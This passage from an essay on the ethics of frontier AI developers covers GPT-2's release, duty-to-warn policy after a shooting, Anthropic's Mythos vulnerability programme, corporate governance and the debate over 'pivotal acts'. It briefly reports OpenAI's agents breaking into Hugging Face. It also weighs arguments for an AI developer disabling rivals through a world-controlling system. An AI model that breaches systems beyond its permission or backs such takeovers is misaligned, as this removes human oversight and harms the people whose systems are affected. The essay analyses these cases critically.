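- Later that month two master's students at Brown University, with no experience of language models, published a full-size copy. Training it took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.
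- In November OpenAI released the full model.

In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues defended the Brown release by arguing that many others could do the same and that such models help detect machine-written text. They had tried several times to reach the GPT-2 researchers with technical questions, without success. Leahy did reach people, and the conversations changed his decision, so deliberation seems to have worked where it happened.

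This is the outcome one would expect from the curse. Several groups could have published and most held back, but the group least worried about publication went ahead about six months after the announcement. The Brown students may have been right to publish. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", though it acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat. People also rated text from the full model 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 they gave text from the 774-million-parameter version. If the students were right, GPT-2 shows how easily one group can end the others' restraint, but not that any harm followed.

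In OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) concluded that once OpenAI had described its model and released a small version, keeping the rest secret could no longer stop a determined group from building it. Before the announcement, OpenAI hadn't known whether or how quickly other laboratories would publish similar systems, and afterwards it mostly couldn't find out how far replication efforts had got. The report therefore recommended better communication channels between AI organisations.

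In 2024, Jack Clark, who worked on the release at OpenAI, compared the decision to trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong (quoted in Willison 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). By then, training a model of GPT-2's class cost about $20.

### Who should judge the hacking model

The curse weighs most heavily against publishing the hacking model's weights, because the developer can't undo it and, once its rivals catch up, any one of them could make that decision for all three. The developer shouldn't publish on its own judgement, even if it is confident that defenders would gain more than attackers. It should first persuade outside evaluators who use different tests and have no stake in the release. It should also use its six months to agree on release conditions with its rivals, since an agreement would come too late once one of them had published.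 They should work through a regulator to avoid trouble with competition law.

General release through the developer's own servers needs nearly as much outside agreement, because the developer can't undo any attacks that follow. A staged release is better because the developer can stop between stages and ask for other opinions. The unilateralist's curse is no reason for the developer to doubt its own caution about criminals, and rivals will be able to undo the effect of that caution in six months anyway.

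But no other company can help defenders during those six months, so a developer that refuses in effect vetoes that help. It should lean towards helping unless independent security experts agree that the risk of a leak is too high. It can pause the successor on its own judgement, because its pause doesn't bind its rivals, and if they propose a joint pause it should accept despite mild doubts. It should rule out breaking into rivals' computers, because that would let whichever company fears the others most decide for everyone. Lobbying for export controls leaves the decision to a government.

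## Intervening against dangers that others create

A developer that holds its own model back still leaves people exposed to criminals, careless users and rivals, and it may learn of these dangers before anyone else does. It can respond in several ways, listed here from the one that leaves other people most free to the one that overrides them most:

1. It can warn the public that attacks are about to become easier. Everyone remains free to ignore the warning.
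2. It can report a user who seems to be planning violence to the police. This breaks the user's confidence and may bring armed officers to an innocent person's door.
3. It can give defenders early access to a model. They can refuse it, but people outside the chosen group have no say in the choice.
4. It can lobby for a law that restrains a rival. The rival loses some freedom, but only if a government agrees.
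5. It can disable a rival's project. The rival, its staff and its customers then lose something that no public body decided to take from them.

The more an intervention overrides others' decisions, the stronger the justification it needs. An intervention that overrides less can still do more harm. For example, a careless warning about a software flaw could help attackers more than a lobbying campaign hurts a rival.

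### The duty to warn

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university hospital that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and about two months later Poddar killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

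People normally have no legal duty to protect strangers from each other, but the court made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. A chatbot company's relationship with its users is weaker, since it has never examined them and its staff read very few of their conversations. But its product may be helping a user plan an attack, and its software can search every conversation for signs of one. The analogy supports a moral duty to act on serious threats the company actually finds, but it doesn't settle how a court would rule.

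OpenAI faced such a decision in 2025, when its systems flagged a ChatGPT user's conversations about gun violence. It banned the account in June. The Wall Street Journal reported the following February that about a dozen employees had debated what to do and that some had wanted to tell the Canadian police. OpenAI did not, because it saw no credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, which was its threshold for a report. On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. After the attack, OpenAI contacted the police and also discovered that the user had opened a second account despite the ban.

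US and Canadian privacy law allowed, but did not require, a company to disclose a customer's information in an emergency that threatened someone's life. This may have let OpenAI report the user earlier, though it is debatable whether conversations eight months before an attack amount to an emergency. OpenAI had thought the conversations serious enough to ban the user, but a ban, while it protects the company's product, does not protect the people around the user.

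Later that February OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria. A user no longer has to reveal a target, a method and a time before the company will consider a report, and OpenAI said it would have reported the Tumbler Ridge account under the new criteria. It also promised a direct point of contact with the Canadian police. The company still sets these rules itself and can change them.

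A looser rule also catches more innocent people. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 of 800 million users are planning an attack. A filter that catches all 80 but wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others will produce about 80,000 false alarms. If human reviewers dismiss 99% of those, the company will still report ten innocent people for every attacker. Some users may also stop confiding in the chatbot, as a dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* feared patients would stop confiding in therapists. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that state laws imposing a mandatory duty to warn had raised homicides by about 5%, perhaps because patients confided less. Although this is one statistical comparison between states, it is a reason to limit reports to threats against life that a trained person has reviewed.

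### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 is the closest real counterpart to the test case. According to Dario Amodei, the company first had models of this class in February. On 7 April it announced that it would not sell the model to the public. Instead, it set up a programme called Project Glasswing to give access to a group of organisations that maintain important software.

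Willison (2026) quotes the reasons Anthropic gave in its announcement for withholding Mythos. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic expected the same ability to spread soon, perhaps to people who would not use it safely. In a May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic added that nobody, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Its own scaling policy did not require it to withhold Mythos, so the company unilaterally showed more restraint than even its published commitments required, while also intervening to help defenders.

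Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names the outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations got access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of these organisations, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

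By late May the first partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Reviewers checked 1,752 of the findings that the model had rated most serious. About 91% were real flaws, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

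Flaws were repaired much more slowly than they were found. The May figures below come from Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, which copied them from the company's public tally. The later ones come directly from Anthropic's dashboard. All the figures cover only open-source software and include flaws found by other Claude models.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
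|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, maintainers received more than six new reports for every flaw they are known to have fixed. The backlog tripled, although some of the reports will be mistaken, because Anthropic sent well over half of them without outside review, and some fixes go unannounced. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic as early as May to slow down. Companies that repair their own code can move faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws with a weaker, publicly available model. There were too few people to check and repair the software, and early access to a model that is better at finding flaws doesn't add any. In August Anthropic opened Mythos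 5, the successor, to more defenders and set up a $35 million fund for open-source security (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026)).

In June Anthropic made Mythos-class models generally available with stronger safeguards. In an October reply to a critic, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei wrote that selling the model to everyone at once would have made more economic sense, and that by delaying, Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He said the delay allowed many companies to secure their systems before such models became widely available.

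Both halves of that account are hard to check. Anthropic has given no figure for the lost revenue, and R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* suggests that a shortage of computing power also influenced the decision. If Anthropic couldn't have served the model to everyone in April, withholding it cost less than Amodei implies. The benefit depends on when attackers would otherwise have had something similar. In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by October Anthropic was saying the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. That supports the warning, but it also means thousands of reported flaws were still unfixed when a rival model had nearly the same ability to exploit them.

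In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project a fantastic public-relations move, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. His complaint about patching is fair. His claim about other models is harder to accept, because he offered no comparison, and Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. Anthropic did keep unpatched flaws secret, but publishing them would have helped attackers. It now posts a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, so that outsiders can later check that it didn't invent or alter the details.

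Restricting access may also have worked less well than intended. Tech Trenches says an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement.

### Choosing whom to protect

Anthropic's decision about who could use Mythos also determined whose software would be safer when similar models arrived. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asks who gains most when only companies that already dominate their industry have the best models. Amazon and Google, both launch partners, are also investors in Anthropic. In *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, Romero (2026) anticipates ordinary users' complaint that people who mean no harm can't have the model either. He accepts that this is true but thinks nobody should expect a company to sell such a model openly.

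Large software makers were a defensible place to start, because a flaw repaired in Windows or Linux protects everyone who installs the update, including people Anthropic has never heard of. But this reasoning applies only to shared software. A regional hospital that runs its own outdated system gets nothing from a repaired browser, and it will never get help under a rule that favours targets affecting 100 million people. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools, while about 200 organisations had them or were about to get them in June.

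Anthropic also knew of flaws that it had not reported. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 to maintainers after such a review. It blamed a lack of capacity. VulnCheck, a security company, checked the public records and found 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. Those cases did no harm, but they show that other people, possibly including criminals, can find the same flaws while a report waits. A company that searches other people's software for flaws therefore takes on a duty to tell them what it finds, or at least to search no faster than it can report.

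In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic deserves credit for not using the flaws itself when it could have. He writes that "great power was on offer, and that power was refused". He also asks who will decide when wider access is safe. The US government made part of that decision when it ordered Anthropic, under export-control rules, to suspend access to Mythos 5 and another new model, Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company later restored access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations with the government's approval.

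### Acting against a rival

Lobbying is the mildest way to act against a rival, because someone else makes the decision. In his October reply, Amodei says that Anthropic kept arguing for export controls on chips for China even though it depends on industry partners who disagree. His stated reason is that the controls would let democracies negotiate safety agreements from a position of strength. The controls would also slow some of Anthropic's competitors. A mixed motive doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason for a developer to make its case in public, where the rival can answer.

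Disabling a rival removes that safeguard. The most ambitious argument for it comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he reasons roughly as follows:

1. Soon after one developer can build artificial general intelligence, several others will be able to.
2. Unless something stops them, one of them will build a system that kills everyone.
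3. The first developer's restraint doesn't stop the others.
4. Someone must therefore use the first controllable system to carry out a "pivotal act", which prevents anyone else from building a deadly one.

Yudkowsky thinks no mild act would be enough, because any system powerful enough to stop every other AI project in the world would itself be dangerous.

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, had argued against plans of this kind about two months earlier, in an essay called *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He objects to the intention as well as the act, because the plan can do damage even if the company never carries it out. A company that plans to impose its will on every other developer has to recruit people who find this acceptable. Its rivals and governments will eventually learn of the plan, and will then have good reason to distrust the company, hide their own work from it and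 hurry. Inside the company, staff who accept the use of force to settle the world's future are more likely to fight over who will control the system when it is ready.

Critch also finds a gap in the argument for pivotal acts, because even if someone must stop dangerous projects, it doesn't follow that the first developer must. That developer could show governments what its system can do and leave enforcement to them. Critch's sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, describes a change of course that many people and institutions bring about through many acts. He admits that this takes more coordination, but thinks it may be more practical in the end and involve less extreme risks.

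Yudkowsky's side can answer that even coordination that would eventually work may come too late. Governments might need five years to agree on enforcement, for example, while the second developer needs only six months to catch up with the first. Critch's argument doesn't rule this out. Whether it should worry a developer depends on how long the first developer's lead will last and how quickly governments will react once the danger is visible.

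But a shortage of time doesn't justify a pivotal act that a company can't carry out safely. Such an act requires a very powerful system that does what its makers want, and Yudkowsky believes that nobody knows how to build one. A developer that tried anyway might cause the disaster it meant to prevent. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares call for an international agreement, enforced by states, to halt the development of superintelligence. His view therefore implies that no company should now attempt a pivotal act.

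### Tests borrowed from war

States have argued for centuries about when one of them may use force to stop another's wrongdoing. The hardest cases are those in which the force is unauthorised. In 1999, without the approval of the UN Security Council, NATO bombed Yugoslavia to stop the persecution of Albanians in Kosovo, and an independent commission judged the campaign "illegal but legitimate". In *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001), an international commission set up by Canada proposed six tests for future interventions: just cause, right intention, last resort, proportional means, reasonable prospects of success and right authority. Most of what a company does is far less violent than bombing, so it needs to meet all six only when it acts by force or intrusion.

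A company can have a just cause to intervene. The commission had in mind large-scale loss of life, actual or likely, which an attack on hospital networks could cause. For self-defence, lawyers still cite the standard that Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, set after British forces destroyed an American steamer, the *Caroline*, in 1837. He required a danger that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A rival's training run that may produce a dangerous model next year falls well short of this standard. A release planned for tomorrow comes closer, though the rival may still dispute the evidence.

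The condition of last resort is much harder to satisfy. The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows that a government can cut off access to a frontier model. A developer with evidence that a rival's model is dangerous can give it to the same officials, and sabotage isn't a last resort until they have refused to act or run out of time. The developer has fewer options if the rival is in a country whose government won't act, but diplomacy and export controls remain available.

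Proportionality and the prospect of success both count against disabling a rival. Doing so could disrupt any hospitals and banks that depend on the rival's computers. The rival's engineers could use what they know to rebuild, probably in greater secrecy, and other developers would expect to be attacked next. Helping defenders fix security flaws does better on both tests. It does little damage if the developer keeps the flaws secret until they are repaired, and each installed patch permanently closes a flaw, even if the programme as a whole runs late.

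A private company can't give itself legitimate authority, however good its judgement. It doesn't need to when a software owner accepts its list of flaws, because the owner has authorised the help. Repairs made without the owner's consent need authority from elsewhere. In 2021 the FBI got a court's permission to remove hackers' tools from hundreds of private computers without asking the owners first. A developer that broke into strangers' systems to fix them would have neither the owners' consent nor a court order. It would also face the unilateralist's curse, since the most alarmed company would decide for all the others.

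### Six months to help defenders

The developer in the test case should start equipping defenders at once and treat repair as the bottleneck. If open-source maintainers fix only about one flaw in eight within six months, as Anthropic's figures suggest, most flaws on a long list will still be unfixed when the two rivals catch up. The developer should therefore report the most dangerous flaws first, pay people to check and patch them, and slow its search when reports pile up. It should let an outside body help choose who gets access, and reserve some places for hospitals and utilities that can't afford to pay.

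It should also warn the public now, without describing the flaws, that such attacks will become cheaper within months. If it stages the release and a customer appears to be preparing an attack that endangers lives, it should tell the police and the likely target.

General release would defeat the intervention by giving attackers the same tool before most of the repairs were made. Withholding the model from everyone would waste the lead. A staged release is suitable if the developer waits for evidence about repairs before each stage. These tests don't settle whether to pause the successor, which is a question of restraint, but a pause would free engineers to help with the patching.

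The developer may lobby openly for export controls or for a rule that binds both its rivals and itself, but it may not break into its rivals' computers. It has six months in which it could inform governments and help defenders, so a break-in would fail the tests of last resort and legitimate authority, even if the developer turned out to be right about its rivals.

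## What a company owes beyond obeying the law

A developer can obey every statute and not interfere with its rivals' computers, yet still make money in ways that endanger strangers. Its directors look after other people's investments, so they can't simply act on their own consciences. Business ethicists disagree about what directors owe to anyone other than the owners, and about whether obeying the law is enough.

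### Owners and everyone else a company affects

In *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (1970), the economist Milton Friedman argued that executives work for the owners and should do what the owners want, which is usually to make as much money as possible. He argued that an executive who spends company money on a social cause is in effect taxing the owners without being elected to. But he also said that a company must follow the basic rules of society, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom". People often leave out this condition and summarise his argument as permission to do anything legal.

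Ethical custom condemns some lawful sales. A shopkeeper shouldn't sell an axe to a man who has just threatened his neighbour, even if no law forbids it. Selling a tool for hacking hospitals to anyone with a credit card seems similar, so a director who follows Friedman can't decide whether to sell it just by asking lawyers if the sale is legal.

Custom is a weak guide here, though, because there are no inherited customs about training AI models. Friedman also thought an executive shouldn't cut pollution further than the law or the company's own interests required. If the damage from a hacking model counts as pollution, his view leaves the problem to a government that may not have acted. A follower of Friedman can reply that the custom against recklessly endangering lives is much older than computers and covers new ways of doing so. This reply is convincing for releasing the hacking model,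 but less so for training its successor, because people disagree about whether training endangers anyone.

In *Strategic Management* (1984), R. Edward Freeman argued that managers should consider all of a company's stakeholders, meaning anyone who can affect the company's success or is affected by its activities. These include shareholders, staff, customers, suppliers and neighbours. A developer that followed Freeman would find out which hospitals and banks its model exposes to attack, and would talk to them before deciding on a release.

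When the product is frontier AI, almost everyone alive is a stakeholder. The economist Michael Jensen objected in 2001 that managers who must serve many groups, with no rule for weighing one against another, can't make a reasoned choice between them. Nobody can hold such managers to account either, since they can defend almost any decision by pointing to a group it helped. Freeman's answer is that managers should look for decisions that serve several groups at once before they assume somebody has to lose. Releasing the hacking model to software maintainers first does this, because it protects hospitals and still lets the developer charge for the model. But Freeman gives directors no rule for choosing when investors want the successor now and the public would be safer if it came later.

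### Profiting from market failures

In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), the philosopher Joseph Heath argues that companies should be allowed to pursue profit because competition usually turns that pursuit into cheaper and better goods. This happens only under certain conditions, for example that companies pay the costs they cause and customers know what they are buying. Economists call a breakdown of these conditions a market failure, and much regulation exists to correct such failures. But legislators are slow and inspectors can't see everything. Heath concludes that a company must not profit from a market failure, even if the law hasn't dealt with it.

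Suppose general release of the hacking model would earn the developer $300 million and cause $500 million of expected damage to hospitals and banks that aren't its customers. The release is profitable only because the developer doesn't pay for the damage. If it did, it would lose $200 million. Heath's approach rules out this release even though no statute prohibits it.

The approach also limits lobbying. In *Business Ethics Without Stakeholders* (2006), Heath says a company should not oppose regulation that corrects a market failure, seek protection from competitors or put up barriers to new ones. A developer may therefore ask for export controls because its rivals' models are dangerous, but not because they are cheap. Tech Trenches complains that a company that has just listed on the stock market could afford to comply with the federal law Amodei wants much more easily than a small challenger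 could. Heath could still accept the law if it addressed a real danger and cost newcomers no more than necessary. He would find it harder to accept a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. The draft, which became public in October 2026, would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic soon said it would revise that part.

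Heath recognises a difficulty with his view. If a careful company pays for harms that its rivals leave others to bear, the rivals can charge less and may drive it out of the market. The careless companies then take over its customers, and the outsiders it tried to protect are no better off.

Heath's comparison of business with sport provides part of the reply. Players may try as hard as they like to win, but an opponent's foul doesn't entitle them to commit one. A company therefore has no excuse for behaving badly if behaving well would only reduce its earnings. If behaving well would bankrupt it, it has some excuse, at least for minor harms that its rivals would cause anyway, and it should press for a rule that binds them all. But a company that can survive only by putting strangers' lives at serious risk has no right to survive, because competition is supposed to benefit people and in this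 case it doesn't.

Heath's approach is also incomplete because it is mainly about efficiency. An efficient market can still leave a poor hospital unable to afford protection, and Heath leaves that kind of unfairness mostly to governments.

### Human rights, whatever states do

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. Under Principle 11, companies should avoid infringing people's human rights and should address any harm to those rights that they are involved in. According to the official commentary, this responsibility goes beyond obeying national law and applies whether or not states meet their own human rights obligations. A developer that follows the Principles therefore can't defend a dangerous release on the grounds that no law prohibits it.

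The commentary also states that good works don't make up for a failure to respect rights. This standard is much stricter than one that lets directors weigh benefits against harms. If a release helps criminals shut down a hospital, the patients still have a valid complaint against the developer, even if its models later discover new medicines.

In practice the Principles mostly call for due diligence. A company should look for the ways its business could harm people, consult those at risk, act on what it finds, and check whether the action worked. If a customer is doing the harm, the company should use whatever influence it has over that customer and consider ending the relationship. When it can't address every harm at once, it should start with the most severe ones and those that would become impossible to repair if it waited.

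No court can enforce the Principles directly, but a more serious weakness is that they don't specify how likely a harm must be before exposing someone to it infringes a right. Nozick had the same problem with driving. Part of the answer is severity, which depends under the Principles on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can put it right. A small chance of many deaths therefore calls for far more checking than a large chance of a billing error. This helps a developer decide how thoroughly to check, but it doesn't set a level of risk at which the developer has to stop.

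### What a public benefit corporation must balance

Directors who accept one of these accounts must still act within their company's legal form. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. According to Anthropic's prospectus, quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a stated public benefit. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The 2021 version, which Willison (2026) quotes, referred instead to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity".

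This legal form is close to Freeman's view, and Jensen's objection applies to it. Delaware law doesn't set how much weight directors must give each of the three interests. A court will accept the directors' balance if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and didn't make a decision that no sensible person would approve. The form therefore lets directors put safety ahead of profit but hardly ever compels them to.

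The people a company endangers can't sue over the balance its directors strike. Only shareholders can, and they need to own 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, whereas 2% of the company would have cost about $22 billion. Investors who want more profit could sue, and so could a charity that wants more caution and has $2 million to spend on shares. The court would apply the same test in either case, and that test is lenient toward directors.

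### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic added a second safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It is designed to have five trustees who have no financial stake in the company and have experience in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. The Trust holds a special share that earns no money but lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. According to Kingston, a professor of business ethics, the Trust's appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

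Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can't directly dismiss the CEO, Dario Amodei, or block a release, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It would have to replace directors until the board was willing to act. That could take too long in an emergency, so it matters a lot whether the trustees choose independent directors in advance.

Others can also override the Trust. Before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could end it, according to Fortune (2026). Under the structure in the prospectus, the seven founders jointly hold one share with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. He also thinks the Trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Once enough founders have left, the Trust will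 have more power than anyone else in the company, so its choice of trustees may matter most many years from now.

Formal power may not be enough. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that he was chief executive again five days later, after a campaign by Microsoft and staff who held valuable equity. Anthropic's lawyers told worried investors that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic. But Anthropic's employees also own shares, and a Trust that stopped a lucrative model would be asking them to accept a loss.

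### The ranking in OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's directors work under a stricter rule. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities there, not to oppose the change, and they obtained binding terms in return.

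On questions of safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests. This rule is stricter than what philosophers call lexical priority, which lets a lower principle count once the higher one is satisfied, for example as a tie-breaker. Companies and regulators rarely make a ranking of principles binding, and this one removes much of the vagueness of the ordinary duty to balance competing interests.

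The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk limits. The committee's chair can attend the company's board meetings but cannot be one of the company's directors. The Foundation appoints and can remove those directors.

Two gaps remain. Somebody has to decide whether a question is about safety or business, and nearly every release involves both. The mission is also broad enough that a director could sincerely argue that a faster release will benefit humanity. The terms were in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a good rule for directors doesn't guarantee a secure test environment. A critic interviewed by Fortune expects OpenAI to ask the attorneys general for looser terms if its structure makes it hard to go public.

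### Anthropic's listing and the price of safety

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record. The offering and a private sale to business partners together raised more than $100 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The new shareholders got very little control. The founders can outvote them, and the Trust elects most of the board, which exempts Anthropic from some of Nasdaq's independence requirements. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on the committee that oversees nominations and governance.

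Anthropic's prospectus is unusually open about how safety may hurt its business. The company warned that its precautions "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors that do not adopt similar constraints", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. It disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft, and that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind its rivals, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). It also told investors that its governance could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests even in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, which cites a draft.

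Delaying a release is expensive because customers move quickly to newer models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the quarter before the filing came from models less than six months old. Anthropic wrote in the draft that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. It also called its safety work "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, but didn't say how much it spends on it, as Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* points out. The only recent indication is Anthropic's earlier statement that safety took about 6% of its AI research computing power in one sample week in July.

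Lawyers put every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so these warnings don't show that Anthropic will accept the costs. Mowshowitz thinks the company wanted to sound like a normal business, so it played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. The warnings still weaken Friedman's complaint about executives who tax the owners, because people who buy shares after reading that the company may give up profit for safety have agreed to that possibility.

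Anthropic's accounts are also relevant to Heath's problem of the company that would go under. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports commitments of about $895 billion for purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate. These commitments give Anthropic a strong incentive to keep releasing models. But it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale. With the proceeds of that sale, this would cover more than three years of payments at the same rate, even with no revenue. Anthropic would lose profit and perhaps its lead if it delayed a release by a few months, but it wouldn't go bankrupt.

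The pressure could grow if that money runs low. Shareholders can't outvote the founders, but the founders may need them to buy more stock. The share price matters to employees too, since those who aren't founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading.

### Four verdicts on the hacking model

None of the four accounts supports general release. It would break the custom against arming dangerous people, which Friedman's executive must respect. The developer would also profit from damage it doesn't pay for, which Heath forbids. A developer that followed Freeman would have to explain the release to the hospitals it had exposed. Under the Guiding Principles, the developer would be contributing to serious harm it could foresee and prevent. All four accounts rule out breaking into rivals' computers but allow a staged release if the checks on customers work.

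Friedman, Freeman, Heath and the Guiding Principles differ over how much help defenders should get. Friedman would let the developer sell them access, or give it away if that served the company or the owners approved. Freeman would have the developer consider the hospitals' needs whether or not they could pay. Heath and the Guiding Principles require the developer to prevent harm from its own model, but they require less once it has withheld that model and the remaining danger comes from its rivals. On both views, paying for repairs against the rivals' future models would then be generous but not strictly a duty, and the developer would be permitted to withhold its model from defenders too.

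These views differ most on whether to train the successor. Friedman's executive would train it unless the owners wanted a pause or the danger was so plain that ordinary custom forbade it. Freeman would have the developer consult the people at risk, but he wouldn't tell it what to do if they disagreed with the investors. Heath would require a pause if training were profitable only because outsiders bore the risk, and a developer with a six-month lead can't claim that a short pause would ruin it. The Guiding Principles would require the developer to investigate the danger before training, and to wait until it has a credible way to prevent the gravest harms.

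## By what right a private company decides

Directors can learn from business ethics what to weigh in a decision, but the field assumes that the decision is theirs to make. A developer could be correct about a model and still have no right to settle the matter for everyone else. A retired judge who studies a murder case at home may reach the correct verdict, but she can't send anyone to prison. The court has the authority to try the defendant even if it gets the verdict wrong.

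### Legitimacy and non-domination

Philosophers call the right to exercise power over people legitimacy. On an account that goes back to John Rawls, power is legitimate only if those who hold it can justify it with reasons that the people subject to it could reasonably accept.

In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit asks instead whether anyone can check the power. He imagines a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave does as he likes, but only while the master allows it. Pettit calls this domination, which means that one party can interfere in another's life at will and the other can't control whether it does. A dominated person doesn't become free because the powerful party behaves well, so a developer can't answer Pettit by pointing to its good record.

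The philosopher Seth Lazar applies similar ideas to AI in *Power and AI* (2022). He asks what a power is for, how its holders use it, and who holds it. A good purpose answers only the first question. For example, if a company used AI fairly and for good ends to govern what people may read, Lazar would still ask what gave that company the authority.

The case against frontier developers runs as follows:

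1. Anyone who decides how much danger a whole society faces, or who in it gets protection, exercises public power.
2. Developers do this when they build a dangerous model, when they withhold one, and when they intervene against dangers from others.
3. Public power is legitimate only if the public has authorised it and can check it.
4. Nobody has authorised the developers, and outsiders can hardly check them.
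5. Developers therefore have no right to make these decisions, even if they make them well.

The usual reply is that a company, like any private person, is free to decline to build or sell something. A locksmith doesn't need the town's permission to refuse to teach lock-picking. If nobody is entitled to a company's product, refusing to supply it leaves people no worse off than if the company had gone into another business.

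This reply works for restraint but not for the other two kinds of decision. Building or releasing a dangerous model exposes people to a risk they haven't agreed to, and intervening can override what they have decided for themselves. The second premise is too broad, because a developer needs much less authority to hold back than to go ahead.

### When the public depends on the product

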